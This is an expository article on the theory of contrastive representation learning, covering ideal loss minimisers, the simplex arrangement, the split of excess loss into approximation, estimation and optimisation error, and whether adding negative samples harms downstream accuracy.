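# Why trained networks depart from the ideal minimisers of contrastive losses

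## Contrastive losses, their ideal minimisers and three sources of error

Contrastive learning trains a neural network to turn inputs, such as images or sentences, into vectors, so that related inputs end up close together and unrelated inputs far apart. The function f that maps each input to a vector of d numbers is called the representation, or encoder. Training requires no human labels, only a way to find related inputs. Engineers then use the vectors for classification, document search or matching captions to pictures.

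Much of the theory studies an ideal representation, the one with the lowest possible loss given unlimited data, an unrestricted function and a perfect optimiser. Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022), in *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt In Contrastive Learning?*, proved in a simple model that this representation does not get worse as training contrasts each input with more unrelated ones. Earlier theory had suggested that it might, and a few experiments had shown a small drop in accuracy. If the ideal representation does not get worse, the drop in accuracy may come from the gap between it and trained networks. Gradient-based training may miss the global minimum, the architecture may be unable to express the ideal representation, or the minimiser on a finite sample may differ from the ideal one. Comparing these explanations requires exact definitions of the loss, the ideal representation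 and the gap.

### Anchors, positives and negatives

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method for images. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph in a batch (the group of images that the network processes in one training step) by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring. For a given photograph, one copy is the anchor, x, and the other is the positive, x⁺. The copies of the other photographs in the batch are the negatives, x₁⁻ to xₖ⁻. The largest batch that Chen and colleagues used held 8,192 photographs, which gave 16,384 copies, so each anchor had one positive and k = 16,382 negatives.

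Much of the theory instead obtains its positives by picking a class, such as "dog", and drawing two different photographs from it. Any two dogs can then form a pair, so the loss itself pulls all dogs together. When the positives are altered copies of the same photograph, known as augmentations, the loss links two dogs only if their altered copies sometimes look alike. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, call augmentations disjoint when copies of two different inputs never coincide, and argue that augmentations in practice overlap too little to explain why contrastive learning works. In the disjoint case, the loss does not favour placing two dogs together over placing a dog beside a lorry.

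### The logistic and hinge losses

Write vᵢ = f(x)·f(x⁺) − f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻) for the gap between the anchor's similarity to its positive and its similarity to the i-th negative. The dot is the inner product, which for vectors of length one equals the cosine of the angle between them. The logistic contrastive loss is

L(f) = E log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−vᵢ/τ)), with i running from 1 to k,

where E stands for the average over random draws of the anchor, the positive and the k negatives, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. Some papers use its inverse, β = 1/τ. The formula is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier that must pick the positive out of k + 1 candidates, where each candidate's probability is proportional to exp(similarity/τ). Van den Oord and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named it InfoNCE. A network that gives every input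 the same vector has all its gaps at zero and a loss of log(k + 1), about 9.70 with 16,382 negatives.

Suppose the anchor has similarity 0.8 to its positive and 0.1 and −0.2 to two negatives. The gaps are 0.7 and 1.0. At τ = 0.5 the loss is log(1 + e^(−1.4) + e^(−2)), or 0.32; at τ = 0.1 it is about 0.001. At a low temperature, a modest gap is therefore enough to bring the loss close to zero. Current systems use even lower temperatures. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) trains its text-embedding models at τ = 0.02, where a gap of 0.1 makes the positive about 148 times as probable as the negative.

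The hinge version of the loss averages max(0, maxᵢ(1 − βvᵢ)) instead. Only the negative most similar to the anchor counts, and the loss falls to zero once every gap reaches τ. In the example, it is 0.3 at τ = 1 and zero at τ = 0.5. With a single negative, it equals the margin triplet loss up to a constant factor, which penalises any gap below a fixed margin (here τ). Both losses are convex in the gaps but not in the network's weights, because the gaps depend on the weights in a complicated way.

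### The latent-class model

*A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model behind the class-based theory. The model has C latent classes, a distribution ρ over them, and a distribution D_c over inputs for each class c. For each training example, a class c is drawn from ρ, then x and x⁺ are drawn independently from D_c. For each of the k negatives, a fresh class is drawn from ρ and an input is drawn from that class. The classes are latent because the learner sees the inputs and which of them form a pair, but never the class.

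A negative can come from the anchor's own class. This is called a collision, and with C equally likely classes it happens to each negative with probability 1/C. Collisions limit how low the loss can go, because when the anchor, positive and negative all come from the same class, no function can systematically score the positive above the negative. With k = 1, the loss on those draws therefore averages at least log 2. Practitioners call these negatives false negatives, and the pretraining loss in *Giga-Embeddings* masks the ones it detects.

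Arora and colleagues let classes overlap, so a picture of a dog by a tree can belong to both "dog" and "tree". Awasthi and colleagues assume for their main results that classes do not overlap, which makes "the class of x" well defined. Disjoint augmentations also fit the model, as a degenerate case in which each photograph is a latent class, its altered copies are the members, and C is the number of photographs. Theorems about latent classes still hold in this case, but the classes are not the ones anyone wants to recognise.

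The loss L(f) above, averaged over the whole data distribution, is the population loss. Nobody can compute it exactly for real data, so training minimises the empirical loss Lₙ(f), the same average taken over a finite sample of n anchors with their positives and negatives. Theorists usually give each anchor k fresh negatives, but batch training reuses the same inputs as negatives for many anchors. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, need a separate analysis when all anchors share one set of negatives.

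There is also some disagreement over which population loss is the right target. One option keeps k in the definition, as above. Li and colleagues instead contrast each positive with the entire population of negatives:

L∞(s) = E τ log E′ exp((s(x, y′) − s(x, y))/τ)

Here y is a positive for the anchor x, y′ is a negative, E′ averages over all negatives, and s(x, y) is a similarity score that need not come from an inner product. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) showed that, for fixed τ, the k-negative loss minus log k converges as k goes to infinity to the all-negatives loss, apart from the factor τ in front.

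### Two ideal minimisers

Awasthi and colleagues found the ideal minimiser for representations of unit length when the C classes are equally likely and do not overlap. It maps every member of a class to a single vector and spaces the C class vectors so that every pair has cosine −1/(C−1), the lowest value that all pairs of C vectors can share. This simplex arrangement, often called a simplex equiangular tight frame, minimises the population loss for every k and every temperature, under both the logistic and the hinge loss. Under the logistic loss it is the only minimiser, apart from rotated copies and changes on inputs of total probability zero.

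With three classes, the vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart:

```
   cats
      \
       \
        o---------- dogs
       /
      /
   lorries
```

The three vectors are (1, 0), (−½, ½√3) and (−½, −½√3), and the inner product of any two is −½. Two classes would point in opposite directions, and four would sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. In general, this arrangement requires at least C − 1 dimensions for C classes. Ten classes of object easily meet that requirement, but it fails when every photograph counts as its own class. ImageNet, the standard collection for such experiments, has over a million training images, while SimCLR computes its loss on 128-dimensional vectors.

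The loss is above zero even at the ideal minimiser. With three classes, one negative and τ = 1, a third of the negatives are collisions, which contribute log 2 = 0.693 each. The other two thirds have a gap of 1 + ½ and contribute log(1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.201 each, so the average loss is 0.365. Placing dogs and cats at opposite poles and lorries at right angles to both raises the loss to 0.398.

The other ideal minimiser drops the inner product and the unit length. Li and colleagues proved that a scoring function minimises the all-negatives loss exactly when

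s(x, y) = τ log(p⁺(y|x)/p⁻(y|x)) + g(x),

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probability densities of positives and negatives for the anchor x, and g is any function of the anchor alone. The freedom in g arises because the loss contains only differences between scores that share an anchor, so g cancels. Suppose the anchor is a photograph and the candidates are captions. A caption three times as frequent among the photograph's positives as among captions at large scores τ log 3 above one that is equally frequent in both; at τ = 0.1 that is 0.11. The same ratio appears with finitely many negatives. Van den Oord and colleagues derived it and noted that it does not depend on their number, and Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved that the InfoNCE minimiser recovers the ratio up to a factor that depends on the anchor.

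The two ideals differ, even in the latent-class model. For an anchor that shows a dog, the density ratio equals C for every other dog and zero for every lorry. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an unrestricted score for lorries would decrease without limit, while the inner product between equally separated unit vectors for the C classes can fall only to −1/(C−1). In the three-class example, an unrestricted score can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0.231, the part due to collisions. The simplex arrangement stays 0.134 above that at τ = 1, but only about two ten-millionths above it at τ = 0.1. A network's shortfall therefore depends on which ideal it is compared with, and at high temperatures the unit-length constraint can account for a good part of the gap from the unrestricted ideal.

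### The three-term decomposition

Four functions mark the way from the ideal to the trained network:

- f₀, the ideal minimiser of the population loss
- f₁, the function with the lowest population loss among those that the architecture can express, a set known as the function class
- f₂, the function in that class with the lowest empirical loss
- f₃, the network that training actually delivers

The excess population loss then splits as follows:

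L(f₃) − L(f₀) = (L(f₁) − L(f₀)) + (L(f₂) − L(f₁)) + (L(f₃) − L(f₂))

The terms are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. The equation is an identity because L(f₁) and L(f₂) cancel. Where a minimum does not exist, the lowest value that the loss approaches takes its place. The decomposition comes from Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, which applies it to supervised prediction and averages each term over random training sets. A larger function class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, and a larger sample lowers the estimation error.

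Awasthi and colleagues offered three explanations, each of which corresponds to one of the terms. Missing the global minimum is optimisation error, using an architecture that is not expressive enough is approximation error, and failing to generalise from a finite sample is estimation error. They also mention that experimenters form positives differently in practice than in theory. This difference has no term of its own, and it changes L and therefore f₀.

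Approximation error and estimation error cannot be negative, since f₀ is at least as good as anything in the function class and f₁ is the best member of the class. Optimisation error can be negative, because f₂ is the best on the sample but not necessarily on the population. Training that stops short of f₂ may reach a network with a higher training loss and a lower population loss. Suppose, in the three-class example, that L(f₁) is 0.380, L(f₂) is 0.420, and the trained network reaches the poles-and-right-angles arrangement, with its loss of 0.398. The approximation error is then 0.015, the estimation error 0.040 and the optimisation error −0.022, for a total excess of 0.033. A negative optimisation error can at most cancel the estimation error, because f₃ also belongs to the function class and so cannot have a lower population loss than f₁.

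Bottou and Bousquet concluded that because the empirical loss only approximates the population loss, there is little point in minimising it very precisely, and the time saved can go into processing more examples. They analysed models that are linear in their parameters, which excludes deep contrastive networks. Of the algorithms they compared, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters on one random example at a time, was the worst at minimising the empirical loss but gave the best generalisation in a fixed computing time.

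Other authors keep the optimisation error non-negative by measuring it on the sample, as *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does with Lₙ(f₃) − Lₙ(f₂). The three terms then no longer add up exactly to the excess loss. Instead, the excess loss is at most the approximation error, plus twice the largest difference between Lₙ and L anywhere in the function class, plus the optimisation error. This inequality is useful for proving guarantees, but any failure to reach the minimum of Lₙ increases the bound, so the exact identity is needed to tell whether stopping short of that minimum does harm or good.

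### What can be measured

An experimenter can compute the training loss Lₙ(f₃) directly. The loss on inputs held out of training estimates L(f₃), provided that the test uses the same k, temperature and method of forming positives as training. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. This gap is different from the estimation error because it concerns the trained network f₃, while the estimation error concerns the empirical minimiser f₂, which the experimenter does not have.

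Finding f₁ or f₂ would require solving a non-convex problem over all the weights of a network and proving that the solution is a global minimum. Any trained network gives an upper bound on L(f₁), but there is usually no matching lower bound. Researchers therefore study the three terms indirectly, by changing the architecture, sample size or length of training and observing how the measurable losses change.

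The ideal loss L(f₀) is known in toy models. For the simplex arrangement, it can be calculated from C, k and τ. Saunshi and colleagues built another toy model out of strings of +1s and −1s, in which the lowest possible loss is 4.939. A small multilayer network trained with Adam, a standard gradient method, reached 5.039, an excess loss of 0.100. Even in this toy model, we can't tell from the total how much each of the three errors contributed.

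On real data, the lowest achievable loss, or floor, is unknown. Ryu and colleagues showed that for an unrestricted score the floor of the k-negative loss is log(k + 1) minus a divergence, which measures how far the distribution of positives lies from that of negatives. Computing the floor therefore requires knowing the data distribution. With all negatives in the loss, the floor is −τ times the mutual information between anchor and positive, which is how much knowing one tells about the other. Ryu and colleagues cite a theorem by McAllester and Stratos that, without assumptions about the distribution, the lower bound on mutual information that can be guaranteed from N examples is no more than about log N. For a million pairs, that limit is roughly 14 nats (units of the natural logarithm), however much information the data contain. A held-out loss that has stopped falling is therefore weak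 evidence that a network is near the ideal.

### From the loss to a downstream task

People usually care about how well a representation works on a downstream task, not about the contrastive loss itself. They most often measure this by linear evaluation, in which they freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its vectors with labelled data, and report accuracy on a test set. SimCLR's best encoder reached 76.5% on ImageNet this way. Chen and colleagues also discard the projection head, the last few layers, before the test, so the classifier does not use the vectors on which the loss is computed. The loss uses the head's 128-number output, while the classifier in their standard set-up receives the head's 2,048-number input.

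Awasthi and colleagues formalise the test by giving each class c a weight vector w_c of length at most one. They apply the logistic or hinge loss to the score differences f(x)·(w_c − w_c′) between the correct class c and each other class c′, then take the lowest average loss over all choices of weights. Without the cap on length, scaling up the weights could drive the logistic loss towards zero for any linearly separable representation. Arora and colleagues also study the mean classifier, which uses the average representation of each class as that class's weight vector.

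Excess contrastive loss is an unreliable guide to downstream error. The poles-and-right-angles arrangement has an excess loss of 0.033, yet a linear classifier separates its three classes perfectly. The opposite case, low excess loss with high downstream error, is more worrying. Li and colleagues prove that the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative falls short of its best possible value by at most √(2Δ), where Δ is the excess of their all-negatives loss divided by τ. This bound is loose, since Δ = 0.02 permits a shortfall of up to 0.2. More importantly, "positive" has the same meaning here as in training. If the positives were two crops of one photograph, the theorem guarantees good retrieval of the other crop but doesn't cover distinguishing breeds of dog. Jiao and colleagues argue more generally that a prediction guarantee needs an additional link between the contrastive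 objective and the task.

When Chen and colleagues applied only one kind of alteration, their network identified the positive pairs almost perfectly but learned poor representations. For cropping, they conjecture that crops of one photograph share a distribution of colours, so a network can match them by colour alone. In the toy model of Saunshi and colleagues, two representations both attain the minimum loss of 4.939, but a linear classifier scores 100% on one and 50%, no better than guessing, on the other.

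## Does adding negative samples damage the ideal representation?

Engineers usually make the batch as large as their hardware allows, which makes k large too. Two theoretical papers argued that k can become too large. The more negatives an anchor has, the more likely some of them are to come from its own class, and the loss then penalises the network for placing two dogs, for example, close together. If this made the ideal representation worse, it would be enough to explain a drop in accuracy at large k, and better optimisers, larger networks and more data would not prevent the drop.

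### Coverage and collisions

Arora and colleagues proved that a low contrastive loss implies a low classification loss. For one negative, equally likely classes and the hinge loss at τ = 1, their inequality is

L_sup(f) ≤ (L(f) − p)/(1 − p),

where p is the probability of a collision and L_sup is the loss of the mean classifier when it has to tell two random classes apart. The proof replaces the positive and the negative by the average vectors of their classes. Because the loss is convex in the gaps, this can only lower it (Jensen's inequality). What remains is the mean classifier's loss if the two classes differ and exactly 1 if they coincide, so L(f) is at least (1 − p)L_sup(f) + p.

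With k negatives, the probability of at least one collision is pₖ = 1 − (1 − 1/C)ᵏ. The factor 1/(1 − pₖ) equals (C/(C−1))ᵏ, which grows exponentially in k. The downstream task in this version also involves up to k + 1 classes, so different values of k are hard to compare.

Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning*, removed this difficulty by fixing the task as classification into all C classes. Their bound for the hinge loss is

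L_sup(f) ≤ (2/(1 − pₖ)) · ⌈2(C−1)H/k⌉ · (L(f) − pₖ),

where H = 1 + ½ + … + 1/(C−1) and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The middle term measures coverage. A set of k negatives compares the anchor's class with at most k others, while the task compares it with all C − 1. The proof therefore pools independent sets of negatives until the pool contains every other class with probability at least one half. How many draws this takes is known as the coupon collector's problem, after the collector who wants one of each card. The average is (C−1)H, and twice the average is enough.

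As the number of negatives k grows, coverage improves but collisions become more frequent. With ten classes, the factor in front of L(f) − pₖ is 113 for one negative, 34 for ten and about 75,000 for a hundred. Ash and colleagues estimated that the best k for C classes is roughly 1/(log C − log(C−1)), which is close to C, and concluded that the number of negatives should grow with the number of concepts in the data.

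A bound can be loose, so they also built an example. It has C equally likely classes with two members each. The representation f₁ merges the classes in pairs, sending all four members of each pair to the same basis vector (a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere). The representation f₂ gives each class i its own basis vector eᵢ but sends the two members to (1 + ε)eᵢ and (1 − ε)eᵢ. For classification, f₂ is clearly better because the mean classifier's hinge loss is ε/2, compared with 1 for f₁.

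The contrastive loss of f₁ is 1 − (1 − 2/C)ᵏ, because f₁ incurs a loss of 1 whenever a negative comes from the anchor's class or its partner. Without a collision, f₂ has an average loss of ε²/4 + ε/2. With collisions, its loss averages between 1 and 1 + ε, depending on how many there are. For 40 classes and ε = 0.35, the values that Ash and colleagues plotted, the losses are:

| k | f₁ (merged pairs) | f₂ (separate classes) |
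|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.388 |
| 50 | 0.923 | 0.851 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 1.116 |

Of the two, f₁ has the lower loss up to k = 9, f₂ from 10 to 67, and f₁ again from 68 onwards. At small k, the negatives rarely include the partner class, so merging the two classes adds little to f₁'s loss. At large k, almost every draw contains a collision, so the spread within f₂'s classes raises its loss.

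Arora and colleagues had given a similar example, which compares a useful representation with one that maps every input to zero. The useful one maps the two members of each class to vectors of length 1.5r and 0.5r. Once k is comparable with C, collisions make the useful representation's loss grow like r², while the zero map's loss stays at 1.

In both examples, however, the learner can choose between only two functions, and neither is the ideal minimiser. Setting ε = 0 in f₂ gives a representation that maps each class to a single unit vector. Its loss is pₖ, or 0.025, 0.224, 0.718 and 0.920 at the four values of k in the table. This is lower than the loss of either function at each k, and the representation's mean classifier has zero loss.

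### Why the minimiser stays the same for every k

Awasthi and colleagues proved that this holds in general for unit-length vectors and non-overlapping classes. They first show that merging a class into a single point never raises the loss.

We start with any representation f and one class, such as dogs. We draw a dog x* at random and define a new representation that maps every dog to f(x*) and leaves the other classes unchanged. We only need to show that the new loss, averaged over x*, is no higher than the original loss, because at least one choice of x* must give a loss no higher than that average.

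Suppose first that the anchor is a dog. For negatives from other classes, the gap is f(x)·f(x⁺) − f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻). Raising the first term to 1, its maximum for unit vectors, cannot raise the loss. For negatives that are also dogs, the gap averages to zero because the positive and the negative come from the same distribution. Because the loss is convex, replacing these gaps with zero cannot raise the average loss. The merged representation produces these gaps, with zero for dog negatives and 1 − f(x*)·f(xᵢ⁻) for the others.

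If the anchor is a cat and q of the negatives are dogs, the old representation may scatter the dogs over q points, while the new one puts them all on one. The proof therefore also requires that replacing the q gaps with q copies of one of them, chosen at random, does not raise the loss on average. The logistic loss has this property because the logarithm is concave. For example, if two dogs contribute exp(−v/τ) = 1 and 3 to the sum inside the logarithm, the loss is log(1 + 1 + 3) = 1.61. Two copies of the first dog give log 3 = 1.10 and two copies of the second give log 7 = 1.95, an average of 1.52. The hinge loss has the property because a maximum is never smaller than an average.

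Repeating the argument for every class reduces the representation to C points, one per class. Under the logistic loss, each merger strictly lowers the loss unless the class was already a point. Collisions therefore don't make it better to spread a class out. They add some loss that no representation can avoid, and spreading the class out increases that loss on average.

The last step of the proof arranges the C class vectors and assumes that the classes are equally likely. The squared length of the sum of these unit vectors is C plus the inner products of all C(C−1) ordered pairs. It cannot be negative, so the average cosine α between two classes is at least −1/(C−1). Because the classes are equally likely, exchanging their vectors does not change the loss. Averaging over all assignments of vectors to classes and using convexity again shows that the loss is at least what it would be if every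 pair had cosine α. Lowering α widens the gaps and reduces the loss, so the minimum is at α = −1/(C−1), which is the simplex arrangement.

Neither part of the proof depends on k, the number of negatives, so the ideal representation has the same downstream loss for every k. With ten classes and τ = 1, the logistic classification loss of the simplex arrangement stays at 1.38 (it is above zero because the weight vectors have a maximum length of one), while its contrastive loss rises from 0.33 with one negative to 3.70 with a hundred.

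### What the bounds can and cannot show

An upper bound can rise with k even if the quantity it bounds does not. With the hinge loss at τ = 1, the bound of Ash and colleagues does not rise with k at the minimiser, because the simplex arrangement has a contrastive loss of exactly pₖ, so the exponential factor is multiplied by zero.

Under the logistic loss, the bound subtracts the average of log(1 + number of collisions) instead of pₖ, and the difference stays positive. For the simplex arrangement with ten classes, the bound is about 35 at k = 10 and about 100,000 at k = 100. A representation that maps every input to the same vector has a classification loss of log 10 = 2.30, so a bound of 100,000 carries no information.

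The exponential factor comes from a wasteful step in the proof, which discards the contribution of all the other negatives whenever a draw contains a collision. With ten classes and a hundred negatives, over 99.99% of draws contain a collision, yet on average 90 of the negatives come from other classes. Awasthi and colleagues kept those negatives in their proof. In at least half of draws, the number of collisions is no more than its median, which leaves about k(1 − 1/C) useful negatives when classes are equally likely. Their bound for the logistic loss is a multiple of L(f), and the multiplier falls as k grows until it settles at 4. They attached little importance to this bound because L(f) itself grows like log k, even for the ideal representation.

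Nozawa and Sato (2021), in *Understanding Negative Samples in Instance Discriminative Self-supervised Representation Learning*, had already addressed the same step in a setting closer to SimCLR, where the positive is an altered copy of the anchor's photograph. They replaced the probability of having no collision with the probability that the k + 1 sampled classes include every class. With ten classes and k = 31, the first probability is about 0.04 and the second 0.69. As k grows, the second tends to 1, so the weight on the classification loss tends to one half instead of zero. For small k, the bound is uninformative. With 100 classes, the probability of seeing every class still rounds to 0.00 at k = 255. The bound also has a term that compares altered copies of one photograph with those of others from the same class. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, this term barely changed with k.

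A sharper result comes from Bao, Nagano and Nozawa (2021), in *On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses*. They return to positives drawn from the anchor's class and bound the mean classifier's loss from both sides. For unit vectors and equally likely classes,

L(f) + log(Ck/(k+1)²) − 2 log cosh(1/τ) ≤ L_sup(f) ≤ L(f) + log(C/k) + 2 log cosh(1/τ).

The logarithmic terms cancel the growth of L(f) with k, and no exponential factor appears. For the simplex arrangement with ten classes, a hundred negatives and τ = 1, the upper bounds compare as follows:

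| | Classification loss |
|---|---|
| Bound of Ash and colleagues | about 100,000 |
| Bound of Awasthi and colleagues | 14.8 |
| Bound of Bao and colleagues | 2.27 |
| Actual value | 1.38 |

The distance between the upper and lower bounds of Bao and colleagues is 4 log cosh(1/τ) + 2 log(1 + 1/k). At τ = 1, it shrinks from 3.12 with one negative to 1.74 with very many. The temperature τ affects the distance far more than the number of negatives k does. At τ = 0.1 the distance is at least 37, so we can learn little about any particular network from the two bounds at the temperatures engineers use.

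Bao and colleagues conclude that larger k improves classification because the contrastive loss then approximates the classification loss more closely. Their argument has the same weakness as the argument for harm, because a tighter bound at large k does not prove that the minimiser is better. They also found that their inequalities never exclude the best possible classification loss, even at small k, which agrees with the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues.

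### Classes of unequal size

The simplex arrangement is optimal only for equally likely classes. For unequal classes, the merging argument still applies, but the best positions of the C points can change with k. Awasthi and colleagues conjectured that even with unequal classes, the classification loss of the ideal representation never increases with k. This is true for two classes, because the ideal representation places them at opposite poles for every k.

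Awasthi and colleagues tested the conjecture numerically for three to nine classes. Once each class is a single point, the loss is a convex function of the table of cosines between classes, so a search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. For each number of classes, they drew four sets of class probabilities. They ran stochastic gradient descent 400 times for each setting, averaged the resulting tables and computed the classification loss. Of the 28 curves, 22 decreased strictly with k. The other six were not monotone, which would refute the conjecture if the numbers were exact. They suspect numerical imprecision, which is plausible because they estimated the gradients from random samples, but the simulation leaves the conjecture undecided.

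Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues analysed the geometry for unequal classes in more depth in *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026). They proved that for strictly convex losses, including the logistic loss, the optimal table of cosines is unique for every k and can be realised in C − 1 dimensions. The optimum generally has no closed formula, but standard convex solvers can compute it. Within a group of equally probable classes, every pair has the same cosine, and every member has the same cosine with any given class outside the group.

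Severe class imbalance can change the ideal representation. Nguyen and colleagues considered one majority class and several equally rare minority classes. Once the majority class is common enough, the ideal representation sends all the minority classes to one point, opposite the majority, so no classifier can tell them apart. For a version of the logistic loss that divides the sum over negatives by k, they proved that this happens whenever the majority class makes up at least 92.92% of the data, whatever k and C are. The true threshold can be lower.

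The case of three classes can be worked out by hand and shows how k can matter. This example uses the ordinary logistic loss at τ = 1, with class probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If both minority classes start at the pole opposite the majority and move slightly apart, each becomes more similar to the majority by some small δ, which raises the loss, while their similarity to each other falls by 4δ, which lowers it. With one negative (k = 1), staying merged is best if the majority class is at least 8.4 times as common as each minority class. Here it is 11.3 times as common, so they stay merged.

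The minority classes also stay merged with two negatives, but they separate with three and remain separate in the limit of very large k. When the anchor belongs to the majority class, most of its negatives are collisions, and these dominate the sum inside the logarithm. A slightly closer minority class then adds less to the loss, so separating the minority classes lowers the loss overall. The best possible accuracy is 92.5% on the merged representation, while a linear classifier can reach 100% on the separated one. Adding negatives therefore improves the ideal representation in this example, as the conjecture would suggest, but the example does not prove the conjecture, which concerns every set of class probabilities and every increase in k.

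### Measurements on trained networks

Ash and colleagues reported the clearest evidence of harm. They used Wiki-3029, which contains 200 sentences from each of 3,029 Wikipedia articles, and the task is to identify which article a sentence comes from. They drew positives from the same article, as in the latent-class model, and kept the batch size at 1,000 while varying k. The encoder averaged learned vectors for the words in a sentence. Accuracy rose quickly until about k = 50 and then declined slowly. Within each setting, accuracy differed by two to three points between the best and worst values of k.

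In the same experiment, Ash and colleagues removed all negatives from the anchor's own article, and accuracy improved by 1.5% with 200 articles and k = 1,000, so collisions had harmed this network. But even without collisions, accuracy still fell slightly at very large k, which they attributed to unstable optimisation. The predicted link between the best k and the number of classes was also weak. With the mean classifier, the best k rose slowly as they added articles, but with a trained linear classifier it was 50 for any number of articles.

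Awasthi and colleagues point out that the drops in the earlier papers are only 1–2% and may be noise from training. This seems unlikely for Wiki-3029, where the standard deviation over five runs was at most 0.28 points. It is more likely that the drop is real and the encoder is far from the ideal one. The encoder averages word vectors, so it can hardly map 200 different sentences to the same point. Some spread therefore remains within each class, and every additional collision penalises it, as in f₂.

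Ash and colleagues got a different result with images. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, nearly every combination of k and batch size performed equally well when positives came from the same class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, same-class positives gave better results with smaller batches. When they used altered copies as positives, accuracy tended to rise with k on both datasets. For example, on SVHN with a batch size of 256, the mean classifier's accuracy rose from 62% at k = 2 to 77% at k = 128.

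Nozawa and Sato also found higher accuracy with more negatives when using altered copies. On CIFAR-10, linear evaluation accuracy rose from 82.0% at k = 31 to 87.7% at k = 511. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it rose from 57.9% at k = 127 to 59.5% at k = 1,023. They increased the initial learning rate in proportion to k + 1, so the number of negatives may not account for the whole improvement.

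Awasthi and colleagues designed their own experiments to match the theory as closely as they could. They paired images with the same label as positives, without cropping, blurring or otherwise altering them, so training used labels, unlike in ordinary contrastive learning. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose steadily from k = 1 to k = 512.

They also compared the trained network's geometry with the simplex arrangement. On CIFAR-100, the average cosine between the mean vectors of two classes was 0.003, close to the predicted −1/99 = −0.010, with a spread of 0.04. The close average is weak evidence for a simplex, because a hundred random directions in 128 dimensions would also have an average cosine near zero. The spread is more informative. It would be about 0.09 for random directions, so training did space the classes more evenly than chance.

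The variance within classes was 0.52, whereas the theory predicts zero. For unit vectors, this means two images of the same class had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48. Classification accuracy was 64.76%. The network thus fell short much more in pulling each class together than in keeping the classes apart.

The average cosine can be misleading. In a run on five CIFAR-10 classes, the ten pairwise cosines averaged −0.23, close to the predicted −0.25, but ranged from −0.37 to 0.06. Any set of C unit vectors that sum to zero has an average cosine of exactly −1/(C−1), however unevenly they are spaced, so even four classes placed in pairs at two opposite points would match the predicted average.

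### Candidate explanations for the gap

Given the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues, the drops could still come from optimisation, approximation or estimation error. They suggest that optimisation error may grow with the number of negative samples, k, if the global minimum becomes harder to reach. Approximation error could explain the drop with the word-averaging encoder on Wiki-3029. They add that real classes may overlap slightly, whereas their theorem assumes no overlap.

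Their remaining explanation is that positives are formed differently in practice, and this can change the ideal representation itself. Suppose there are two dogs and two cats, with one negative and τ = 1, and the positive is always a copy of the anchor's own photograph. Putting the dogs at one pole and the cats at the other gives a loss of 0.410. Placing the four photographs at the corners of a tetrahedron lowers it to 0.349, because a negative that shows the other dog no longer coincides with the anchor.

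Nguyen and colleagues state that, for equally likely classes, the class-level simplex stays optimal even when the anchor and its positive have more in common than their class. The tetrahedron is a counterexample. Their proof compares only arrangements in which each class's mean vector has length one, but the class means in the tetrahedron have length 0.58, so the proof does not cover it. If each photograph is treated as its own latent class, the tetrahedron is ideal for every k by the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues. In this arrangement, the two dogs are no more similar to each other than either is to a cat.

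## How the number of negatives changes the training signal

Awasthi and colleagues suggested that the global minimum of the contrastive loss may become harder to reach as the number of negatives, k, grows. This would require extra negatives to weaken or distort the gradient that separates the classes, and whether they do depends on the loss. Extra negatives can make this gradient vanish almost completely under the hinge loss, but they mostly strengthen it under the logistic loss, which SimCLR uses.

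### Separated classes compared with a single point

For C equally likely classes that do not overlap, and τ = 1, the best representation is the simplex arrangement. A worthless representation maps every input to the same point. The difference between their losses is how much training can lower the loss by separating the classes, which gives us a first idea of the signal.

At the single point, every gap between positive and negative similarity is zero, so the hinge loss is exactly 1. In the simplex arrangement, it equals the probability of at least one collision, 1 − (1 − 1/C)ᵏ, because only collisions have a gap below 1. The difference between the two representations is

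1 − [1 − (1 − 1/C)ᵏ] = (1 − 1/C)ᵏ.

For the logistic loss, the single point gives log(k + 1). In the simplex arrangement, a draw with m collisions gives log(1 + m + (k − m)e^(−C/(C−1))), which we average over the binomial distribution of m. With ten classes, the values are:

| k | Hinge: difference | Logistic: single point | Logistic: simplex | Logistic: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
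| 10 | 0.35 | 2.40 | 1.59 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 3.93 | 3.03 | 0.90 |
| 512 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 6.24 | 5.32 | 0.92 |

As the number of negatives k grows, the difference between the two logistic losses levels off at −log(1/C + (1 − 1/C)e^(−C/(C−1))), or 0.93 for ten classes. Both losses keep growing like log k, but this shared growth does not affect the gradient.

The hinge result also holds for any other representation that puts each class at a single point, wherever those points are. In any draw with a collision, the colliding negative contributes exactly 1 and no other negative can contribute more, so the loss on that draw stays at 1 however we move the classes. Only draws without collisions produce a gradient, and these make up a fraction (1 − 1/C)ᵏ of all draws. With ten classes and 512 negatives, that is about one draw in 3 × 10²³. Lowering the temperature does not help, because it does not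 change this fraction.

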